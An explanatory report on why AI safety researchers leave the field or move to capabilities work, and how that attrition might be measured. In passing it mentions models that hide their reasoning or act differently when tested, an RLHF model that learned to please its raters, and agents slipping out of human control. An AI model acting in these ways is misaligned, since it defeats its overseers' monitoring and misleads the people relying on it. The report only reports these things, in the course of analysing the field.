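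Exits can be good evidence about conditions in a company but poor evidence about the size of the field, though readers could easily get a different impression from the coverage. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) linked Coxon's resignation to researchers' fears that safety was falling behind. This is a fair account of Coxon's worries, but it gives little information about how many people still work on safety. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had similarly presented exits from OpenAI and Anthropic as a single wave of safety researchers walking out.

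### Who announces a departure

Publicly known departures overrepresent people who remain committed to safety. People who resign publicly usually do so to say something about AI risk, so they tend to be the ones who care most about it. Someone who leaves a safety team for better pay or more interesting engineering has no comparable reason to write an essay, and journalists would have less reason to cover the move.

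Suppose that 20 people leave a lab's safety team in one year. Eight take safety jobs elsewhere, four leave the company for other work, and eight transfer to capabilities teams inside it. Four of those who took safety jobs and one of those who left for other work announce their departures, but none of the transfers becomes public. Newspaper readers would see five departures, with 80% of the people staying in safety work, when in fact 20 people left the team and only 40% of them stayed in safety work.

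More generally, let *o* be the share of publicly known leavers who stay in safety work, and suppose they are *r* times as likely as other leavers to go public. The share among all leavers is then

*o* / (*o* + *r*(1 − *o*))

In the example, *o* is 0.8 and *r* is 6. If *r* were 3, the true share would be 57%. If everyone were equally likely to go public (*r* = 1), it would be 80%. Nobody has measured *r*, and it has probably changed over time.

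One reason is that, until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged the agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the documents. Some committed researchers may have kept quiet under those terms, so an increase in public resignations since then could partly reflect more freedom to talk. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to lose, unlike most long-serving employees.

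Internal transfers are even less visible. The company has no reason to announce them, and the person's employer stays the same on LinkedIn. Job titles don't help when safety and capabilities researchers are both "members of technical staff". Izmailov's transfer is traceable only because OpenAI needed a speaker's biography, which mentioned it. Publications can show that someone still does safety research, as they do for Baker and Joglekar, but a lack of publications could mean a transfer, a confidential safety project or an unfinished paper.

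People may also transfer from capabilities teams to safety teams, and those moves are just as hard to see, so the missing transfers could make the field's losses look smaller or larger than they are. Hiring managers told MATS in interviews that labs mostly use existing engineers to build safety research into products, so some people must move in that direction, although not all of that work is alignment research.

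### Rates instead of names

Nine people are publicly known to have left safety jobs at the three largest labs between January and October 2026: Sharma, Burns, Benton, Engels, Heidecke, Robinson and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired. This counts everyone who left their employer, whether or not they still work on safety. Nine equals 8.6% of the 105 safety researchers whom the 2025 field count found at those labs, or 2.4% of Olson's broader estimate of about 373. Both percentages are minimums because they exclude anyone who left without public notice.

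Changes in headcount don't show how many people left, because they also reflect hiring. The available counts also aren't comparable, because the 2024 figure of about 25 people covers one team at OpenAI, and the later totals cover several companies and use other definitions of safety work.

A few figures do come from tracking fixed groups of employees. Of 29 OpenAI authors on four policy papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five still worked there in October 2024, though some people may have been counted more than once. That is a loss of roughly 30% a year, slightly above the 25% for the Superalignment authors. But the figure would be a badly misleading measure of retention in the field, because several of the policy authors left to found Anthropic, where they continued to work on AI safety.

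Investors and recruiters compile company-wide retention rates from public career profiles. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures are at most a rough guide to retention on safety teams, because they cover all employees, and a researcher who transfers from alignment to pretraining counts as having stayed.

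Even so, these figures help show how unusual OpenAI's losses in 2024 were. A two-year retention rate of 67% means losing about 18% of staff a year. At that pace, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but Kokotajlo estimated that 14 left. The figures also suggest how many departures the news might miss in a more ordinary year. At annual losses of 11% (Anthropic's rate) to 18% (OpenAI's), a safety workforce of 373 would lose about 40 to 67 people. The nine known cases from 2026 would then be less than a quarter of the total, and no public record shows where the others went.

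## When does a start-up or a lab job count as capabilities work?

People may disagree about whether a leaver's next job is safety work, even when the job is public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the twelve Superalignment authors, later started the investment fund Situational Awareness, which has put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Richard Ngo, a former AI governance researcher at OpenAI, counts the fund's staff among the AI safety people who are speeding up AI (*What just happened?*, 2026). A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that they don't think of the fund's staff as safety people at all.

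Attrition figures depend heavily on definitions, such as which start-up and lab jobs count as capabilities work. MATS's retention rate is about 80%, but it could be 52% or 85% under other definitions and some plausible guesses about alumni's jobs.

### Aim, task and effect

An aim test classifies a job by the reasons people give for doing it, a task test by what they do all day, and an effect test by whether the output mainly makes AI systems more capable or mainly makes them safer.

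Suppose an engineer speeds up pretraining at Anthropic because they believe the most careful company should stay ahead. Their work is safety work if judged by its aim, but capabilities work if judged by its task or effect. A colleague who joined the interpretability team for the salary and found a way to detect lying would be doing safety work by every test except aim.

A survey can easily ask people about their aims, but almost anyone at a lab can describe their job as good for safety. Some people inside the labs are sceptical too, including Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable models. In a reply to Ngo, Marks wrote that speeding up a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be the best option for someone who wants to improve the world. Marks also thought that filling labs with safety-minded staff to gain political leverage was a weak plan.

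A job's tasks are easier to check than its purpose or effects, because researchers publish papers and companies publish job descriptions. But two people can run the same training code for different reasons and with different results.

The effect test is closest to the definition of capabilities work but the hardest to apply. Effects can take years to appear, and measuring them requires knowing what would have happened without the work.

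The paper *Safetywashing* is the one attempt so far to measure something close to this. It compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. About half of the benchmarks tested were highly correlated with capability, according to a co-author's comment on Ngo's essay. Someone who raises a score on one of those benchmarks may have done little more than build a more capable model. This is useful for judging a research area, but it can't settle whether a particular person's job counts as capabilities work.

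The effect test also requires deciding whose output to judge. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic passes easily if we judge only that person's papers, but may fail if we judge everything the company produces.

### Anthropic's founding

Eight former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and her brother Dario had run its safety team. Ben Mann, another founder, said in the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) that they left because they felt safety wasn't the top priority at OpenAI. By the aim test, none of them left safety work.

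By the effect test, Anthropic as a whole does capabilities work. It now trains some of the world's most capable models and had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Olson roughly counted 373 safety staff across four labs. Even if all 373 worked at Anthropic, they would be only 7% of its employees.

Critics argue that Anthropic drew people away from safety. One commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that most of Anthropic's staff could have been doing alignment research, but that 90% of them now work on capabilities. Without Anthropic, there might have been many more organisations like Redwood Research and METR, and bigger safety teams at other labs. If that is right, Anthropic's founding was probably the largest single move of safety-minded people into capabilities work.

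The 90% is a guess, and the argument can't apply to most of the 5,300. Many of them would otherwise have worked at another technology company, and the safety field had too few founders and senior researchers to absorb thousands more people. The argument is much stronger for the founders and early staff, who were the kind of people the field was short of.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's founders moved into capabilities work when they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei had already led OpenAI's effort to scale up GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics chips, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed more capable models to study. By the task test, he had moved into capabilities work while still at OpenAI, much as Izmailov later did, so a count of resignations would put the loss in the wrong year.

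Ngo complains that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI, helped create the competition that Anthropic now says it must win. But he gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT, and praises the early interpretability research under Chris Olah, another founder. Retention rates are based on numbers of people, so it seems more sensible to sort Anthropic's staff by what each of them does than to give all 5,300 the same label.

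### Six authors, ten years later

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped turn worries about advanced AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward. Dario Amodei was its lead author. Four of its six authors have since founded organisations, and a fifth, John Schulman, had already co-founded OpenAI.

| Author | Path since 2016 | Safety by aim? | By task? | By effect of own output? |
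|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, then chief executive of Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Chris Olah | OpenAI, then interpretability at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US government, OpenAI Foundation board | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Jacob Steinhardt | OpenAI, Berkeley, Transluce | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
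| Dandelion Mané | Google Brain, Protocol Labs; present job unknown | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Four of the six are still in safety work if we judge by the aim of their work, and three if we judge by their tasks. If we judge by the effect of the whole employer, Olah no longer counts and two remain. The share therefore ranges from 33% to 67%, depending on the criterion.

Schulman's case became clearer in July 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab, where he is chief scientist, released a language model with 975 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company trained the model from scratch and published the weights so that anyone could adapt it. The announcement has a section on safety, but the product is a general-purpose model.

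Steinhardt runs Transluce, a non-profit launched in October 2024. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, it builds open-source tools to analyse AI systems. He also designed MMLU, which is the most common benchmark for measuring capabilities, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. A benchmark lets outsiders follow AI progress and gives developers a target, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

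Only one of the six, Mané, seems to have left AI altogether. Protocol Labs Research's undated profile *Dandelion Mane* describes work on SourceCred, a project to create sustainable economies around open-source software.

Christiano's path is the hardest to classify. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover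 risk next year at about 10%* that two months later Christiano was calling for labs to stop their work on algorithms "right now".

It would be odd to classify someone who says that as a capabilities worker, but Ngo still objects to the appointment. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with too little integrity. He expects the appointment to stop Christiano from discussing AI companies honestly. That would be an indirect effect of the job, which a retention survey couldn't detect.

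### Mechanize and the start-ups of MATS alumni

Mechanize is much easier to classify. Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, announced the company in April 2025. The other founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also came from Epoch AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) gives the company's goal as the "full automation of all work". *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, an unsigned summary of a New York Times interview, quotes Besiroglu as wanting a fully automated economy "as fast as possible".

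Mechanize makes training material for AI workers. An AI agent practises in a simulated workplace, such as a software engineer's desktop, and receives a reward when it completes a task. eWeek reported that Mechanize hoped to overcome the unreliability of existing models this way, and that its founders expected large economic gains. They planned to begin with office jobs, since manual work would also require robots. Besiroglu estimated the market as the total of everybody's wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and over $60 trillion worldwide.

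Many people on social media attacked the plan. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more polite. He said he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch AI but was sad to see the new company, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

Mechanize is capabilities work by aim, task and effect. It is less clear whether its founders had been doing safety work before. They came from Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress. Its figures can help governments prepare for severe risks and help investors decide which chips to buy. The safety field lost three people to Mechanize if we count that research as safety work, and none if we don't. An attrition figure therefore depends on how we classify the job someone left as well as the one they took.

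About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded start-ups. MATS names Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. It had supported 446 fellows when it drew up that list, so a tenth would be about 45 people. There must be fewer organisations than that, because founders usually work in pairs or small groups. Some of the 45 may have since moved on.

Apollo Research, as an independent evaluator, does safety work by all three tests. Theorem is harder to classify. It develops AI tools that help prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Such proofs could protect important systems from attack, including by AI. A reliable automatic checker could also identify correct programs, giving developers the kind of reward they need to train better coding models. Whether Theorem's work contributes more to safety or to capabilities would depend on its customers.

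MATS itself decides which companies to label "AI safety startups", and it doesn't say how many still do what they were founded to do. A start-up under pressure from investors may change its product while the alumni data still lists its founders in the same category. Someone would have to check each company's products every year or so to notice the change.

Leaving a lab or joining a start-up doesn't by itself show that someone has moved to capabilities work. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a new non-profit that aims to keep people involved in overseeing AI, as companies increasingly use AI to do it. These researchers are still working on safety after leaving Google.

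### Training on human feedback

The hardest cases are safety-team jobs where the work improves the company's products. The best-known example is work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model so that the second model's scores for its answers go up.

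Christiano and other alignment researchers developed the technique as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. They knew it would have other uses. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei took the view that the research most valuable for safety is also useful for present-day problems. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it makes researchers hard to sort into safety and capabilities groups later.

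OpenAI's InstructGPT project showed how large the commercial benefit of RLHF could be. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo cites this result against Christiano, who has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the small model had learned to please those particular raters, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Ngo later accepted that the real advantage could be much smaller for this reason.

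RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. This may teach it few new skills, but it makes the model much more likely to use the skills it has on the task the user set. That is an alignment success, but it is also the reason people pay for the product, and their money funds larger models.

If the effect test includes this route through investment, nearly all successful alignment research will fail it, because customers prefer systems that do what they ask. To be useful for counting, the test must either cover only direct effects or compare the commercial boost with the gain in safety, which requires numbers nobody has.

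WebGPT is a clearer example of safety researchers doing capabilities work. This 2021 OpenAI project let a language model browse the web. According to Ngo, Schulman persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jeff Wu and William Saunders, to join by arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT, which a researcher from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", later reused much of the code.

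At least some of the team meant WebGPT as safety work, but its tasks and effects look like capabilities work. Wu helped build WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and was later one of the twelve Superalignment authors. If WebGPT counts as capabilities work, he moved from capabilities into alignment research.

### Did the labs turn alignment research towards capabilities?

Ngo thinks such cases are typical. He argues in his essay that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at all three leading labs, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning.

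Researchers at OpenAI said they needed stronger language models to study alignment, so they helped build them. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he warned colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper proposed studying alignment in a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. No such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic had to create one, and Ngo finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly.

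People justified much of this work with the overhang argument. According to this argument, it is safer to make easy improvements now, because otherwise somebody may make them all at once later, when computers are more powerful, and AI will then advance dangerously fast. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would still slow AI down, until almost nothing was left to slow it.

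Ngo criticizes how people justify taking lab jobs, but he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He says someone who wants an exciting job at a lab can nearly always imagine a future in which taking it helps, and that other people in the field were too polite or too afraid to challenge them. He includes his former self in this criticism.

Marks gives the best reply in the comments, though as the leader of an Anthropic safety team he has an obvious interest in the answer. He accepts that alignment work has made AI more commercially valuable and that the overhang arguments look poor in hindsight, but he denies that this settles the matter. He argues that many visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so any real progress on alignment will help sell those products. The question is how large the safety benefits were, and he thinks Ngo assumes they were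 close to zero.

Marks lists several ways things could be worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful on tasks with no clear right answer, which matters if they are to help with alignment. Marks credits part of this to the methods that Ngo criticises. He also defends RLHF as the natural first experiment, because without it, researchers who tried more complicated ways of supervising models couldn't have told whether the complications were helping.

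Ngo answered that these were mostly cases of good luck, and that he doesn't trust anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. But if nobody can work that out, Ngo can't show that alignment research mainly advanced capabilities, and Marks can't show that it didn't. Ngo learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a severe critic of the labs, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used human feedback to train a model to write summaries, for measuring how hard one could push the method before it broke. This made Ngo lean somewhat towards the view that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

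The history is convincing evidence that scaling up GPT-3, building Gopher and adding a browser to a language model were capabilities work, whatever the people doing them hoped to achieve. It is much less convincing as a reason to count everyone on a lab's safety team as a capabilities researcher. Ngo himself exempts some of Anthropic's early interpretability research.

Marks concedes that alignment work on products is often interchangeable with capabilities work, because a company can assign it to staff who don't care much about safety. He still thinks safety researchers should do some of it, partly to learn how real systems are trained. But if the company would have filled the post anyway, a safety researcher who takes it adds less to safety than one would expect from the job title. Hiring managers told MATS much the same, which is a good reason to count people in product alignment separately.

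### One retention rate, four answers

Take 100 MATS alumni. On MATS's figures, about 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 in something else. MATS doesn't publish the details of their jobs, so the next four numbers are assumptions:

- Of the 80, 10 do product alignment at frontier labs.
- Another 15 do other safety work at frontier labs.
- Another 3 work at start-ups whose products mainly make AI more useful.
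- Of the 10 in capabilities, 5 say they took the job to reduce AI risk.

| Classification | Calculation | In safety work | Equivalent yearly loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: stated aim | 80 + 5 | 85% | 8% |
| MATS's own | 80 | 80% | 11% |
| Stricter: daily task | 80 − 10 − 3 | 67% | 18% |
| Strictest: main effect of the employer | 80 − 10 − 15 − 3 | 52% | 28% |

Depending on the rule, the yearly loss among the same 100 people ranges from 8% to 28%. Product alignment accounts for most of the gap between the middle two rows, and researchers whose own work is plainly about safety account for all of the gap between the last two. The strictest rule seems wrong for a measure of how many people do safety research, because it would exclude someone at Google DeepMind who spends every day looking for deception in models. It seems equally wrong to include a pretraining engineer with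 good intentions, as the loose rule would.

The headline figure is probably best based on what people do each day, with product alignment shown separately so that readers can add it back. The yearly losses in the table still depend on the assumption that everyone began in safety work. To get a true attrition rate from these shares, MATS would need to classify each person's first job the same way as their current one.

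## Why do safety researchers leave, and what keeps them?

Safety researchers who move to capabilities work probably do so for money or because safety jobs are scarce, while those who leave a lab or leave AI altogether more often do so because of burnout or lost trust. Nobody has asked a representative group of former safety researchers why they left, so it is hard to say which cause matters most. The evidence comes from job adverts, surveys of people still in the field and public statements by people who quit.

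### Pay and unvested shares

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute both advertised for alignment researchers in London. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000 a year. For its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role, studying whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested, the institute expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000. Anthropic's offer was about three times as much, not counting shares.

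Anthropic pays even more in San Francisco, according to its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that acts as Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered far less for a post requiring high security clearance.

| Employer | Post | Yearly salary | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
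| Anthropic | Alignment, London | £250,000–£270,000 | Shares |
| AI Security Institute | Model transparency, expected level | £85,000–£95,000 | Pension contribution of about £12,800 |
| AI Security Institute | Full scale, junior to most senior | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution of 29% of base pay |
| Alan Turing Institute | Security, not alignment | £45,505–£51,465 | Two-year contract |

The last row is a poor guide to what AI safety charities pay, since some of them compete directly with labs for staff. At the low end, a MATS fellow's stipend would come to $76,800 over a year, about a fifth of the lowest salary in Anthropic's San Francisco range, although MATS also covers housing.

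These pay gaps mostly explain why researchers move from governments and charities to labs. The Anthropic jobs are alignment jobs, so researchers who take them have not left safety work. Finding out whether money also draws people into capabilities work would require comparing pay for alignment and capabilities jobs at the same lab. Pay may still matter indirectly, because a researcher used to a lab salary will find it harder to leave if the company later moves them to a product or pretraining team.

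Shares add to this effect, because employees usually earn them gradually by staying. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Mills (2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that employees had to stay six months before receiving any. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls such rewards "golden handcuffs" and notes that some people stay longer than they think they should. Because these rewards depend on staying with the employer, whatever the role, they can keep an alignment researcher on a safety team, but they can also stop a pretraining engineer from leaving to join an evaluator.

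The financial incentive to stay may soon weaken. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Once employees can sell their shares, researchers who have been waiting for the money can leave. Some will also be rich enough to accept a charity's salary or fund a charity themselves.

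### Too few lasting posts

Many newcomers never get to choose between salaries, because fellowships train far more people each year than the field has new jobs for, and employers lack senior staff to supervise juniors. Many graduates therefore continue on grants. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that 63% of its past scholars applied for independent research funding straight after the programme, and described them as effectively self-employed.

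A fellow whose grant runs out may need months to find a safety job, but one who can train language models can find other technical work much sooner. This is probably the most common way recent graduates move into capabilities work, although the direct evidence is thin and includes only one known case from the 2024 MATS extension. Graduates with a background in policy or philosophy get fewer offers of technical work, so a shortage of safety jobs is more likely to make them leave AI.

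### Burnout

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey of psychological problems among people working on AI safety, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Of the respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% felt like impostors and 59% had experienced burnout. More than half (52%) said such problems reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

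Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. The episode's written summary, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the total as about 80. In a random sample of 80, a result of 45% would be consistent with a true figure from 34% to 56%. This sample was self-selected, and people who are struggling have more reason to answer questions about psychological problems. The published percentages also cover people working on other causes as well as AI safety.

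The survey is also limited as a measure of attrition because it covered only people still doing the work and missed anyone who had burned out and left. The 45% includes people who only thought about working fewer hours, so it is not a forecast that nearly half the field will leave.

The figure is not unusual for research. In an international survey of postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% of about 7,600 respondents had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Postdocs and safety researchers both face short contracts and stiff competition for permanent jobs, which could explain the similar results.

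The other explanation is that thinking about human extinction all day is bad for people. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had spoken to therapists whose patients work on such risks. They described people in a constant state of low-level emergency, who compulsively checked the news and felt unable to slow down. A permanent contract would ease a researcher's worries about income, but not about extinction. Comparing burnout among salaried and grant-funded safety researchers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

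Burnout probably leads people out of AI more often than into capabilities work, since a person exhausted by the risks of AI would get little relief from making it more powerful. In one case from a 2026 residency for AI safety workers, a well-connected newcomer planned a major life change to join the field but soon burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career.

### Changed beliefs and lost trust

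Researchers who become less worried about AI lose their main reason to turn down a capabilities job. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted for its advice on lab jobs warned that colleagues can change a researcher's mind through social pressure as well as good arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Nobody has measured how often researchers change their minds in this way.

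Becoming more worried doesn't reliably make people leave. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Sam Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan points out that both men were still working at Anthropic.

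Coxon had less trust than they did in how the company would act under pressure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected any company in a race to cut corners eventually. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR, also blames competition. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but fear they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

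Researchers who leave because they have lost trust rarely seem to move from safety work to capabilities work. Benton and Jan Leike took other safety jobs, and Coxon, who had worked on training models, decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Lost trust is probably a less common reason for leaving than it appears, because people who leave for a higher salary rarely say so.

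### Should committed researchers leave the labs?

Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, told himself for years that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He now asks researchers who share his concern to quit frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*).

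Bengio argues that no company or country is ready to build very capable AI safely, and he cites recent losses of control over AI agents as evidence. He says chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He also argues that safety teams can't slow the race enough from inside, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He believes researchers have somewhere better to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and in October Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting for his own organisation, but he concedes that researchers have good reasons to stay, above all the labs' information and resources.

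Another critic adds in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve a lab's chances much, and that a contract may prevent researchers from taking important findings elsewhere.

80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of lab jobs mainly speed up dangerous technology, and suggests as a rule of thumb that people avoid such work. But it makes an exception for some jobs in alignment, security and governance, which offer stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. It believes these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. So it disagrees with Bengio much more about the labs' safety staff, perhaps a few hundred people, than about the thousands of other employees.

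That advice was last substantially updated in August 2024, well before the incidents Bengio cites. A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. It gives examples of people who used that influence from inside, such as OpenAI staff whose objections to the company's political activities led to new commitments. It also gives examples of people who used it after leaving, such as Jade Leung, who went from leading governance work at OpenAI to being chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

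Joe Carlsmith, who left the foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help specify how its Claude models should behave, has made the most detailed personal case for joining a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that one person's job can be worthwhile even in an organisation that is harmful overall. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but thinks people must use any time gained to make AI systems safe. He also thinks labs can help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

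His answers to some objections are weaker. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. To protect his independence, he agreed in advance that the company would need to approve only what he writes about his work there, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

When a good alignment researcher resigns, the replacement will probably be somewhat worse, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. 80,000 Hours uses this argument about harmful work, to reject the idea that it makes no difference who does a job, but it applies to safety work too. Bengio could reply that the difference hardly matters if the company ignores the research anyway.

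Access to models is a weaker reason to stay at a lab than it used to be. The AI Security Institute promises its staff access to several companies' models before release, and its transparency team reviews the labs' safety cases. Some work, such as changing how a lab trains its next model, can still be done only from inside. Bengio's appeal therefore seems strongest for people in product alignment, whose jobs the company would fill anyway, and weakest for those whose research directly changes training or release decisions.

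The outside organisations would also need enough jobs for them. If LawZero spent half of its $200 million on staff at $400,000 each a year, including overheads, it could employ 50 people for five years, or about 13% of the safety staff Olson counted at four labs. Anyone who moved would still work on safety, so even a large response to Bengio's appeal need not increase attrition from the field.

### What might keep people

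Longer grants are the easiest measure to assess on paper. Suppose a researcher has a 90% chance of winning each renewal and leaves the field after a refusal. With six-month grants, the researcher needs three renewals to stay for two years, and has a 73% chance of winning all three. With one-year grants, the researcher needs only one, so the chance is 90%. With longer grants, though, funders would spend longer paying people who turn out to be unsuited to research. MATS has lengthened its extension from four months to between six and twelve, so it could check whether later fellows stay in the field more often, though changes to its selection methods over the same period could also affect the result.

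More senior posts would give experienced people a reason to stay and juniors someone to learn from. Governments can create them despite civil service pay limits. At the AI Security Institute, a technical allowance makes up about half of the expected salary for the transparency post, and the pay scale rises to £145,000. That is still far below Anthropic's London offer, so the institute must also rely on its independence and influence on government to compete for staff.

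Better management should cost less than matching lab salaries. Clear expectations and reliable feedback help new researchers most, since they may otherwise lose weeks because they don't know what a supervisor wants. But senior researchers would have to provide this guidance, and they are already short of time, so training existing managers is more practical than hiring many new ones.

By following up with alumni regularly, a programme could find out which graduates were still looking for work after five months, while an introduction or a small grant could still help. Follow-up wouldn't keep anyone in the field by itself, but it would show why people left, which funders need to know to choose between the other measures.

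Nobody has published a test of whether any of these steps keeps people in AI safety. The closest evidence is about mental health support, and it concerns productivity rather than retention. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-led courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says earlier groups of effective altruists and similar participants may have gained four to eight productive hours a week. To reliably detect a rise in two-year retention from 75% to 85%, a trial of longer grants would need two groups of about 250 people each. The largest MATS cohort planned for 2026 had 120 fellows, so several programmes would have to run the trial together.

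## Does training safety researchers help on balance if some move to capabilities work?

Some graduates of safety programmes will move to capabilities work however well funders and employers treat them. Training safety researchers can still be worth the money if those who stay in safety do more good than those who move do harm. Among typical graduates, the good probably outweighs the harm by a wide margin. This is much less certain if we also count the few people who changed the whole industry, especially the founders of the frontier labs.

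### The ratio argument

According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Other critics worried that training programmes were supplying talent to the AI industry. Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to both criticisms in a 2023 post. On the second, he argued that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety work would outweigh adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. He wrote that safety had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation, which he considered pointless.

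A commenter on Asya Bergal's post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, restated the argument with made-up headcounts. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each side. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought that losing half of all fellows to capabilities was a very pessimistic assumption.

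By this measure, almost any programme looks good, including some that few funders would want to pay for. For example, a programme that sent 900 graduates into capabilities work and 100 into safety would still improve the ratio slightly, from 10:1 to 9.9:1.

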